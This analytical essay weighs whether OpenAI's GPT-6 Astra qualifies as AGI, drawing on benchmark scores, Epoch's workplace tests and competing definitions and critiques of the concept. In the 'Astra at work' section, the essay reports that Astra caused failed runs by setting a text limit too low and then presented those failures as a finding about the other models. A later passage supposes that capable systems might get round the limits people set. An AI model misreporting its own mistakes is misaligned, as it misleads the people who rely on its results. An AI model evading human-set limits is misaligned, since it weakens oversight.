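Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, closed the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

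Brockman was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

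Journalists supplied the definition missing from the announcement, but they used different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another of OpenAI's phrases, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a system that worked only at a computer might be smarter than nearly everyone and still leave all the building, cooking and nursing to people. Whether it met the Charter definition would then depend on how much of the economy's work happens at computers.

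OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists benchmark results and does not call the model AGI. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here. Asked how significant declaring AGI would be, Altman said it would have no significance.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang gave no definition, that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. It was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.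 Because his grounds changed, he was probably not applying a fixed test.

Huang's financial interest doesn't make the claim false. It is a reason to give his word little weight and to look at the results.

### One test and two scores

The AGI Society did this on 10 September. It looked for published results from Astra on each of the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and ran no tests of its own. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain, it found only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. For example, the Society's survey includes benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, but OpenAI's launch tables have no results for either. These gaps leave much of the generality that AGI implies untested in Astra, though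 they aren't evidence against it.

Astra scored 62.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

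The software affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort, which can be set to several levels. With the effort set to "none" and its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7 percent, far above its best result with the standard software.

Astra's scores of 63 percent and 100 percent are both accurate, and the disagreement is about which system to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the higher score, while OpenAI sells a model. But it also says that the assembled system uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers can have that system too. A firm that wants to know what it could do with Astra should probably look at the higher figure.

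The lower score is better for comparing models from different developers, because ARC Prize tests them all through the same interface. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the standard software. On that software Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. This view concerns the definition of AGI, because it limits how much help a system may have and still count. But ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI based on the higher score either. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently, but leaves out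 many other parts of intelligence.

If a near-perfect score is enough to count as AGI, several more models qualify. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent.

The published numbers also changed a little. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum reasoning effort. The 99.9 percent came from a lower setting. The Next Web cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise. That much noise could determine whether a system had passed a contractual threshold of 99 percent, though it doesn't affect whether Astra is impressive.

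### Astra at work

The Charter definition is about work, so video game results are weak evidence of whether Astra meets it. OpenAI also published results on tasks that look more like office work.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using software on a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% |

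Astra's OSWorld score of nearly three quarters includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the share it completes could be lower. The score also covers only tasks that work without an internet connection. The larger problem is that OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other AI models. They show that Astra outperforms Sol, but not whether it outperforms humans, as the Charter definition requires.

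Astra's strengths are also uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee combines many tests for the research group Epoch AI and finds that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, found that Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. It would not be obvious to a company which of these results is closer to "economically valuable work".

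Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own staff, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

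Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, with work that met 65 percent of an employee's requirements. They explain that a task at 65 percent is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

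An average like this can hide how rarely a system does the whole job correctly. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system meets each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It averages 95 percent but gets everything right in only 60 percent of its attempts. If it meets each requirement 65 percent of the time, it gets everything right about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements are not independent, so the numbers will differ, but a person still has to check every piece of work to find the errors, which also counts against calling the system "highly autonomous".

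Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. These results don't cover the model that Brockman was describing in September, but they show that two systems can score about the same on benchmarks and differ a good deal at work.

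Epoch's results are the best evidence here against Brockman's belief, if he meant the Charter definition, but they cover only eleven tasks at one research organisation, which don't represent the world's work. Epoch's employees are also a demanding standard of comparison. A model that can't design a good experiment might still handle most insurance claims well. Epoch has partly handed over one job, making basic charts, to Fable 5.1 because it usually gets them right first time. This disagreement is mostly about facts, and a much larger test of the same kind could do much to settle it if the people running it first agreed on how to weight the tasks.

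### The argument that AGI arrived years ago

Some researchers think these tests come too late because AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had arrived.

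Agüera y Arcas told Musser that how general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write a coherent paragraph. Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word. Doing that for a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, and the next word of a detective story may depend on who committed the murder. A system that learns to do this across all kinds of writing acquires broad knowledge of the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task.

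Musser raises the objection that human minds don't work this way. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can sometimes still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning seem to be distinct. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly, and Musser adds that today's models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

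The argument about generality is fairly convincing, since no chess program could have attempted a tax return, a poem and a diagnosis. But this definition gives a board little guidance, because a chatbot from 2023 and GPT-6 Astra both count as AGI under it, and the board would need to know how they differ.

### What the critics mean by "not yet"

The researchers who deny that Astra is AGI don't share a definition either. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet or use so much computing power for simple queries. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason better. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, so it clearly doesn't fit that description.

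Bach and the ARC Prize Foundation both care about efficient learning, but they start measuring it at different points. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes after meeting a new game, and by that measure Astra does better than the foundation's human baseline. Bach also counts everything the system took in beforehand, which makes Astra far worse than any person. Both can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether training is part of learning or more like the evolution that prepared human infants to learn. More games would not resolve that disagreement because it is about the definition.

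Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. But the speed he describes could support the opposite verdict. Most employers would say that a worker who does the same things as a colleague in a tenth of the time outperforms that colleague, and the Charter definition requires only better performance.

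Whether Astra lacks a creative spark is partly a question of fact. OpenAI reports that Astra improved a term in a bound on large gaps between prime numbers that had not changed in more than 80 years. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. These results are hard to reconcile with a complete lack of creativity. Goertzel may mean something more radical, such as inventing a new branch of mathematics, but then the disagreement is about how much creativity AGI requires.

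Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, given how uneven AI systems have been so far. But such failures would disqualify Astra only if AGI has to match all human cognitive abilities, which is how Walsh understood Brockman's claim. Agüera y Arcas could accept every example and keep his verdict, much as we still consider a professor intelligent if he can't catch a ball.

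Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, has helped to develop two tests for AGI. The first is the ten-domain definition, which compares a system with one well-educated adult. The second is a list of ten tasks he drew up with Brundage, of which a system must complete eight. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, agrees that Huang gave no definition but accuses Marcus of moving the target by turning from the first test to the second, which includes several tasks that look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Using more than one test isn't dishonest, and Marcus need not choose between them as long as a system fails both. He would have to choose if a system matched the well-educated adult but completed only five of the ten tasks, because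 it would count as AGI on the first test and not on the second.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further and told Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, so she does not believe Astra has achieved it. Her premise seems to support a more neutral conclusion, that Huang had no good grounds for saying AGI had arrived and nobody else has good grounds for denying it.

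### Whether notes count as memory

Almost every verdict on current systems depends partly on whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning as it works. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that it might. Today's models mostly write things down and reread them later instead. Astra, for example, can keep notes during a long programming job and search its earlier work for details missing from those notes.

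Brockman regards the method as a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to what they need, and he thinks written notes have worked astonishingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class the notes as another of the "capability contortions" that make up for missing long-term memory. They and Brockman could agree on every detail of what Astra did on a job and still score its memory differently.

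Astra would probably fall short of a perfect ten-domain score even if its notes counted in full, because that score also requires a system not to make up facts. Artificial Analysis, using its own knowledge test, measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent for Astra, down from 92 percent for Sol. The ten-domain test may define hallucination differently, so this result only suggests that Astra would fall short.

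### The models that the public cannot use

Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. Someone could reasonably cite the result to argue that OpenAI had reached AGI, but as the AGI Society notes, Astra can't necessarily do what several of the company's systems can do.

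This is why it matters that Brockman's personal belief was about OpenAI, while he left users to judge Astra. Someone could consistently hold that OpenAI has built AGI and that none of its customers have ever used AGI. Listing Astra's mistakes would therefore not answer the claim about OpenAI, nor would citing the Navier–Stokes proof show that Astra is worth buying.

The released product can also be less capable than the tests suggest. OpenAI tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws with the usual safeguards switched off, and Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark. The version for ordinary customers refuses the more advanced of these tasks. For a customer, those refusals are part of the system, but a regulator worried about theft of the model would have to consider what it can do without them.

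A rule that depends on AGI has to specify which systems it covers. If it covers only released products, a company could have AGI in its laboratory for a year without triggering the rule. If it covers internal models, outsiders will often have to rely on the company's account of what those models can do. Either rule also has to specify which software, tools and safeguards evaluators should leave in place.

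### Verdicts by definition

A verdict on whether a system is AGI is much easier to argue about when the definition is stated first. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A reader who thinks AGI should include nursing can see that they disagree with the definition.

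Whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on whether a definition requires some, most or all of what people can do. Astra easily meets definitions that require only a broad range of abilities. It fails those that require everything people can do, because a single well-documented failure is enough to rule it out, and Epoch found several. Definitions that use the word "most" are the hardest to apply, because nobody has settled which tasks to count.

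Cost can matter too, because high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than human workers as well as better. Astra's run at 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players no more than about $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing. Astra would have been cheaper per game only if the test had contained more than a thousand games.

The table applies each definition to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

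| Definition of AGI, or of a related threshold | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities acquired through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, as language models already could in 2023 |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | Morris and colleagues placed much weaker language models at this level |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undetermined | The level requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, without an official list of tasks |
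| Charter definition | Undetermined, but doubtful | It failed Epoch's desk work, and OpenAI's results include no physical work and no comparison with people |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's other wording) | Undetermined | The phrase does not specify which humans or which tasks |
| 100 percent across ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undetermined, but doubtful | A verdict needs a full profile of Astra; its hallucinations make a perfect score unlikely |
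| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Undetermined | It beat the human baseline in one kind of game, which is far from every skill |
| At least eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undetermined | A verdict needs a scored attempt at each task |
| High reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Undetermined | The scale has no point that marks AGI |
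| A compact system that learns better than people from less reading (Bach) | No | It depends on training at an enormous scale |
| All human cognitive abilities (Walsh's reading of the claim) | No | Epoch's staff can design and interpret experiments that it gets wrong |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | It does not do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

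## Whether the concept is well defined

Seven of the twelve definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra above gave no clear result. Longer task lists and more testing would fill some of those gaps. But some researchers think the concept is at fault, in which case testing won't help. They argue that a system can be general only relative to some set of tasks, that humans aren't general either, that calling something intelligent is partly a value judgement, or that nothing special happens when a system reaches human level. These are different objections, and the last could be true even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of AGI.

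### Generality and the choice of tasks

Suppose a program watches a lamp that is either on or off in each minute, and has to predict its next state. The lamp has been on for an hour. If every possible sequence of on and off is equally likely, half of the sequences that begin this way continue with the lamp on. A program that predicts "on" will therefore be right no more often than one that predicts "off" or tosses a coin.

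No system can be general if "general" means good at every possible problem. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, for optimization, in 1997. Every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

The problem with this argument is that it weights all possible sequences equally, and almost all of them are noise. Over 100 minutes of observation, fewer than one possible sequence in a million could come from a computer program shorter than 80 bits. The average therefore measures almost entirely how well a method predicts coin tosses. Real lamps stay on for hours because somebody is at home. A system that exploits such regularities loses performance only in hypothetical worlds that lack them.

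Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids the problem by giving more weight to simpler environments, but its scores depend on which programming language (formally, which universal Turing machine) is used to measure simplicity. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction. A fixed-length translator lets any such language run programs written in any other, so changing the language adds only a fixed number of errors.

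Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of language matters a great deal for an agent that has to act. They constructed a language in which one peculiar environment has a very short description. Everything in that environment looks normal as long as the agent sticks to a certain routine, but if the agent ever departs from the routine, it never gets any reward again. An agent that starts out expecting this environment will keep to the routine as long as the routine yields any worthwhile reward, so it never learns that the threat is false.

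The choice of language can change the scores drastically. If 99.9 percent of the weight goes to an environment in which one opening move earns full reward for ever and the other earns none, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its opening move. In a suitably chosen language, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score in its own language but can score close to zero in another.

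Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, which seems fair, as an exam that gave 99.9 percent of its marks for the first answer would also be unnatural. But nobody has defined what makes a language natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard language, but someone would still have to choose that language.

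This problem, which one of the measure's inventors helped to demonstrate, seriously undermines universal intelligence as an objective measure. Definitions based on paid work or mental abilities avoid it because they depend on a list of tasks rather than a programming language. However, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that any claim about AGI is undefined until somebody supplies such a list.

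Majumdar defines AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. A system is AGI relative to these if it satisfies nine axioms.

- Breadth: it succeeds on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution.
- Adaptivity: it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- Transfer: experience of earlier tasks makes it better at fresh ones.
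- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in cost.
- Robustness: small changes to a task rarely make it much worse.
- Autonomy: it can work from high-level goals without reprogramming.
- Tool use: it does better with tools than without them.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Constraint adherence: it rarely breaks the rules, and doesn't owe its success to breaking them.

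This is a demanding list, and a debatable one. Plenty of clever people are overconfident and would fail on calibration.

The proof that AGI is relative uses two tasks, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system can pass in a world that contains only the first task, but fails in a world that contains only the second. This is correct, but a world with a single task is an odd place to test for generality. The breadth axiom doesn't require the tasks to be varied, so Majumdar leaves most of the definition of "general" to whoever chooses the distribution of tasks.

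Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can end a system's status as AGI. The theorem is weaker, since it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 percent of tasks to count as AGI, and it can do everything in the current mix but would fail at tax returns. It still counts as AGI until tax returns make up more than 5 percent of the mix. A system that already fails on 4.9 percent of tasks could stop qualifying after a shift of about 0.1 percent, but the same is true of any test when a system is close to the pass mark.

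Majumdar uses Rice's theorem of 1953 to show that no computer program can decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The theorem states that no program can always correctly determine from other programs' code whether they have a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Majumdar concludes that an AI system can't certify its own generality, or that of a successor it has designed.

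This has little bearing on whether an evaluator can judge a particular system in practice. Rice's theorem also rules out a program that can always tell whether other software will ever crash, but companies still test their software. They need a reliable verdict on one product, which is much easier to get than an infallible method for all possible products. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have to work within a budget, and an evaluator can learn what a program does in an hour by running it for an hour.

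Sampling also works once somebody has fixed the mix of tasks. If a system succeeds on 950 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from that mix, its true success rate is very probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 percent. Majumdar proves that no finite sample gives a reliable answer for every possible mix at once, but a contract or company plan would need an answer for only one mix.

The statement "this system is AGI" is still incomplete without a range of tasks. Many ordinary words are incomplete in the same way. Someone fluent in French may be lost in a lecture on medieval land law, but we still treat fluency as defined because most people have roughly the same range of conversation in mind. People don't share a similar range of tasks for AGI. Majumdar goes further and calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. That seems too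 harsh when the forecaster uses the Charter definition, because the economy supplies a mix of tasks, even if their weighting is unsettled.

Eddy Keming Chen, one of the philosophers who argue that AGI has arrived, thinks people set too high a standard for generality. In Erika Johnson's article for UC San Diego, Chen points out that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. The conclusion is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Yann LeCun would dispute the premise that humans possess general intelligence.

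### Whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people think of themselves as general, but that this is an illusion. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

LeCun also co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which sets out the argument at length. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. People evolved to handle a narrow range of tasks, such as walking over rough ground and recognising what they see. These tasks feel easy to people but are very hard for engineers to reproduce,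 which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. People don't notice tasks outside this range, such as navigating by echo as bats do.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to an account carried by the investment platform Webull, Hassabis accepted that every real system is somewhat specialised, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it significant that a species that evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

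A simple case suggests that both sides are right. A panel of ten switches has 1,024 settings, and a rule could determine whether a light comes on for each one. The number of possible rules has 309 digits. Most have no pattern, but a person could follow any of them by writing out all 1,024 settings in a notebook. With 40 switches, the notebook would need about a trillion entries, more than anyone could write. Hassabis is talking about what people could do with an endless notebook, and LeCun about what they can do in a lifetime. Any machine would also run out of memory at some number of switches. If such a limit means that people aren't general, then no AI system that anyone could build would be general either, and the word would have no use.

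Human level may still be the right yardstick even if LeCun is right about the word. Makers of steam engines rated them in horsepower because their customers were replacing horses, and it didn't matter whether horses were powerful in any deeper sense. An employer thinking of replacing people with machines has a similar reason to compare the two.

The argument does show that a standard based on matching humans can miss what matters. Goldfeder and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods and does nothing else. A more advanced specialist could transform medicine without getting closer to AGI. A system might also fall short of the human level for years because it lags in one ability that hardly anyone needs from it. This poor fit between the standard and what matters is worst for definitions that require every human ability.

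Goldfeder and colleagues consider the objection that this is only semantics, and that AGI could be a good goal with a bad name. They answer that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because people who believe humans are general will try to copy humans. They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. This drops the word "general" but still compares machines with people. They also leave the question of what makes a task useful to other work. Somebody still has to decide which tasks count, which is the same gap Majumdar found in definitions of AGI.

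### The values in the word

Choosing the tasks is partly a matter of values. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, compares intelligence with health. Doctors can measure blood pressure precisely, but calling someone healthy also implies a view of how a body ought to work. Similarly, calling a system intelligent implies that its abilities are the ones worth having. Presenting a definition of AGI as purely technical hides that judgement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the definition known as universal intelligence as an example.

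As Aguilera Briones argues, "intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Calling something intelligent praises it, people can weigh the concept's many parts differently, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know that others dispute it. But Gallie also expected the rivals to share an exemplar, a case they all accept as a model, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and most of the definitions take it as their model, but LeCun rejects it, and Legg and Hutter deliberately did without it.

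The lack of a shared example of AGI matters because people without one may be using the same name for different things, in which case they could end much of the argument by using different names. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that DeepMind's levels, the ten cognitive domains and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. If one person weighs a parcel and another measures its volume, they have nothing to argue about until somebody has to set the postage. They must then decide whether weight or volume should determine the price, and their measurements can't settle that. Much of the dispute over AGI therefore seems to be ordinary ambiguity, with a real disagreement about values remaining when people have to act on a verdict.

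A concept can depend on value judgements and still be useful. A government that sets a poverty line has to judge what a decent life requires, and people reasonably argue about its judgement, but once it has set the line, statisticians can count who falls below it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think contested concepts are bad in themselves. They cite work by Deirdre Mulligan and others on privacy, where continuing disagreement is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. But that benefit depends on having time, and two companies that share revenue until AGI need an answer when one of them says it has arrived.

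"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" argues that the vagueness of AGI lets people put off decisions. It calls this "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that are harder to fix later. "General" can mean that a system handles many tasks, many kinds of data or many goals, that it copes with tasks it has never seen, or that it accepts problems in ordinary language. A team that promises a general system without choosing among these meanings has postponed deciding what the system must do well, and will have to decide later, perhaps after spending most of its budget.

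Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether better definitions would solve these problems, and admit they can't rule it out. They credit *Levels of AGI* with separating some disagreements that other accounts conflate. But they still want researchers to give up AGI as a goal, partly because people value it as a single unifying vision, while the field needs many specific goals. This argument is more persuasive for a whole field than for a company, which can pursue one goal while others pursue different ones. They also think the term has so much cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting their hopes and fears onto it. Jensen Huang made his announcement without defining the term, which fits that worry well.

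Some critics of AGI as a goal would prefer the field to aim for the support and benefit of human beings, if it must have an overall goal. That goal is at least as contestable as AGI. The critics partly recognise this, since they want democratic processes to work out what it requires. Their argument therefore gives more reason to ask who gets to interpret value-laden goals than to avoid such goals.

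### Whether anything happens at the threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think the search for a definition misses the point. If AGI were as momentous as people say, they suggest in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), it should be obvious when somebody has built it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could doubt and which changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have no visible moment of arrival and no immediate effect.

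Narayanan and Kapoor's case is partly economic. They expect AI at any level of capability to take decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet did, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and governments had to adapt their laws. They also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people let it do. They think people can stay in control at any level of capability, because people decide how much power to hand over. This seems too simple, because a sufficiently capable system might find ways round the limits people set, so its power would not depend only on their decisions.

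They then argue that every kind of definition fails. People care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by features of the system, and the two are only loosely linked. A definition based on effects, such as the Charter's, describes the state of the world as much as the machine. For example, however much an AI system knows, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if hospitals won't let it experiment on patients. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to test, since nobody can easily observe whether a system truly understands. Definitions based on behaviour usually turn into benchmarks, which developers can learn to beat without building anything useful.

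This explains well why the definitions multiply, but it doesn't show that AGI is ill defined. The day a country's population passes 50 million is exactly defined, but nothing important happens on it. A change can also be enormous without having a threshold. People become adults gradually, but a parent who treated a twenty-year-old like a toddler would be making a serious mistake.

A threshold can also matter because people have agreed to act on it. A person's judgement barely changes at midnight on their eighteenth birthday, but they can legally vote the next morning. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a declaration of AGI would be "not an actionable event" with no implications for businesses, but Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time made it highly actionable for both companies. Their argument is much stronger against people who expect the threshold to matter by itself, such as planners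 preparing for a sudden shock in the year AGI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most important exception themselves. If AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, known as recursive self-improvement, some effects might be sudden. In 2025 they doubted this would happen but thought it worth watching for. They also pointed out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could meet one of them and be poor at AI research, or the reverse.

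Their position has since shifted somewhat. In 2025 they considered even a long-term economic transformation uncertain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly the transformation happens. The essay announces a research organisation, STABL, which aims, among other things, to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In STABL's first results, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers they produced.

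Mathematics is a partial counterexample to the slow spread of AI. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was valuable as soon as a computer had checked it, and no firm had to retrain its staff first. But this happened in one field while Astra was still failing at ordinary office tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly predicted that AI would become useful at very different times in different kinds of work. If so, a hospital or an insurer could learn very little from a single date for AGI about when AI will become useful in its own work.

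### Clear cases and converging definitions

Defenders of the concept can accept most of this and still keep it, because a vague word has clear cases as well as borderline ones. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any proposed definition. A machine that learned every human task faster than people do, did it better and more cheaply, and could also do physical work such as bricklaying would count as AGI for nearly everyone, although LeCun would presumably still object to the name. Supervaluationism, a philosophical approach to vagueness, treats a statement as true if it is true wherever one reasonably draws the line. A cautious board could apply the same rule to AGI and act only when every serious definition agrees.

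But today's systems are not clear cases, as the verdicts on Astra show. Defenders may answer that this is temporary, because if AI systems keep improving, they will eventually exceed every proposed threshold by so much that the differences between the thresholds stop mattering. Similarly, people disagree about whether a man of 1.80 metres is tall, but not about a man of 2.10.

This would work well if all abilities improved together, but so far they haven't. The slowest-improving ability that any definition requires determines when all the definitions agree. The table shows an invented system with three abilities, scored so that 100 is the human level. In one scenario, all three scores double each year. In the other, learning from experience improves by only 10 percent a year.

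| Ability | Score today | Reaches 100 if everything doubles yearly | Reaches 100 if learning grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 2 years ago | 2 years ago |
| Office work | 65 | In 0.6 years | In 0.6 years |
| Learning from experience | 5 | In 4.3 years | In 31 years |

Someone who defines AGI by mathematical ability would have declared it two years ago, while someone who requires all three abilities has to wait until the weakest one is good enough. They disagree for about six years in the first scenario and for more than thirty in the second, and further progress in mathematics doesn't shorten the wait.

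The evidence on which scenario is closer to the truth is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's strong abilities are improving faster than its weak ones, and convergence is a long way off. It might come much sooner if AI systems could do AI research by themselves and so work on their own weaknesses. But that would require them to be good at open-ended research, the kind of work Kapoor and colleagues see them doing less well. The rejected papers show only what agents could do in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

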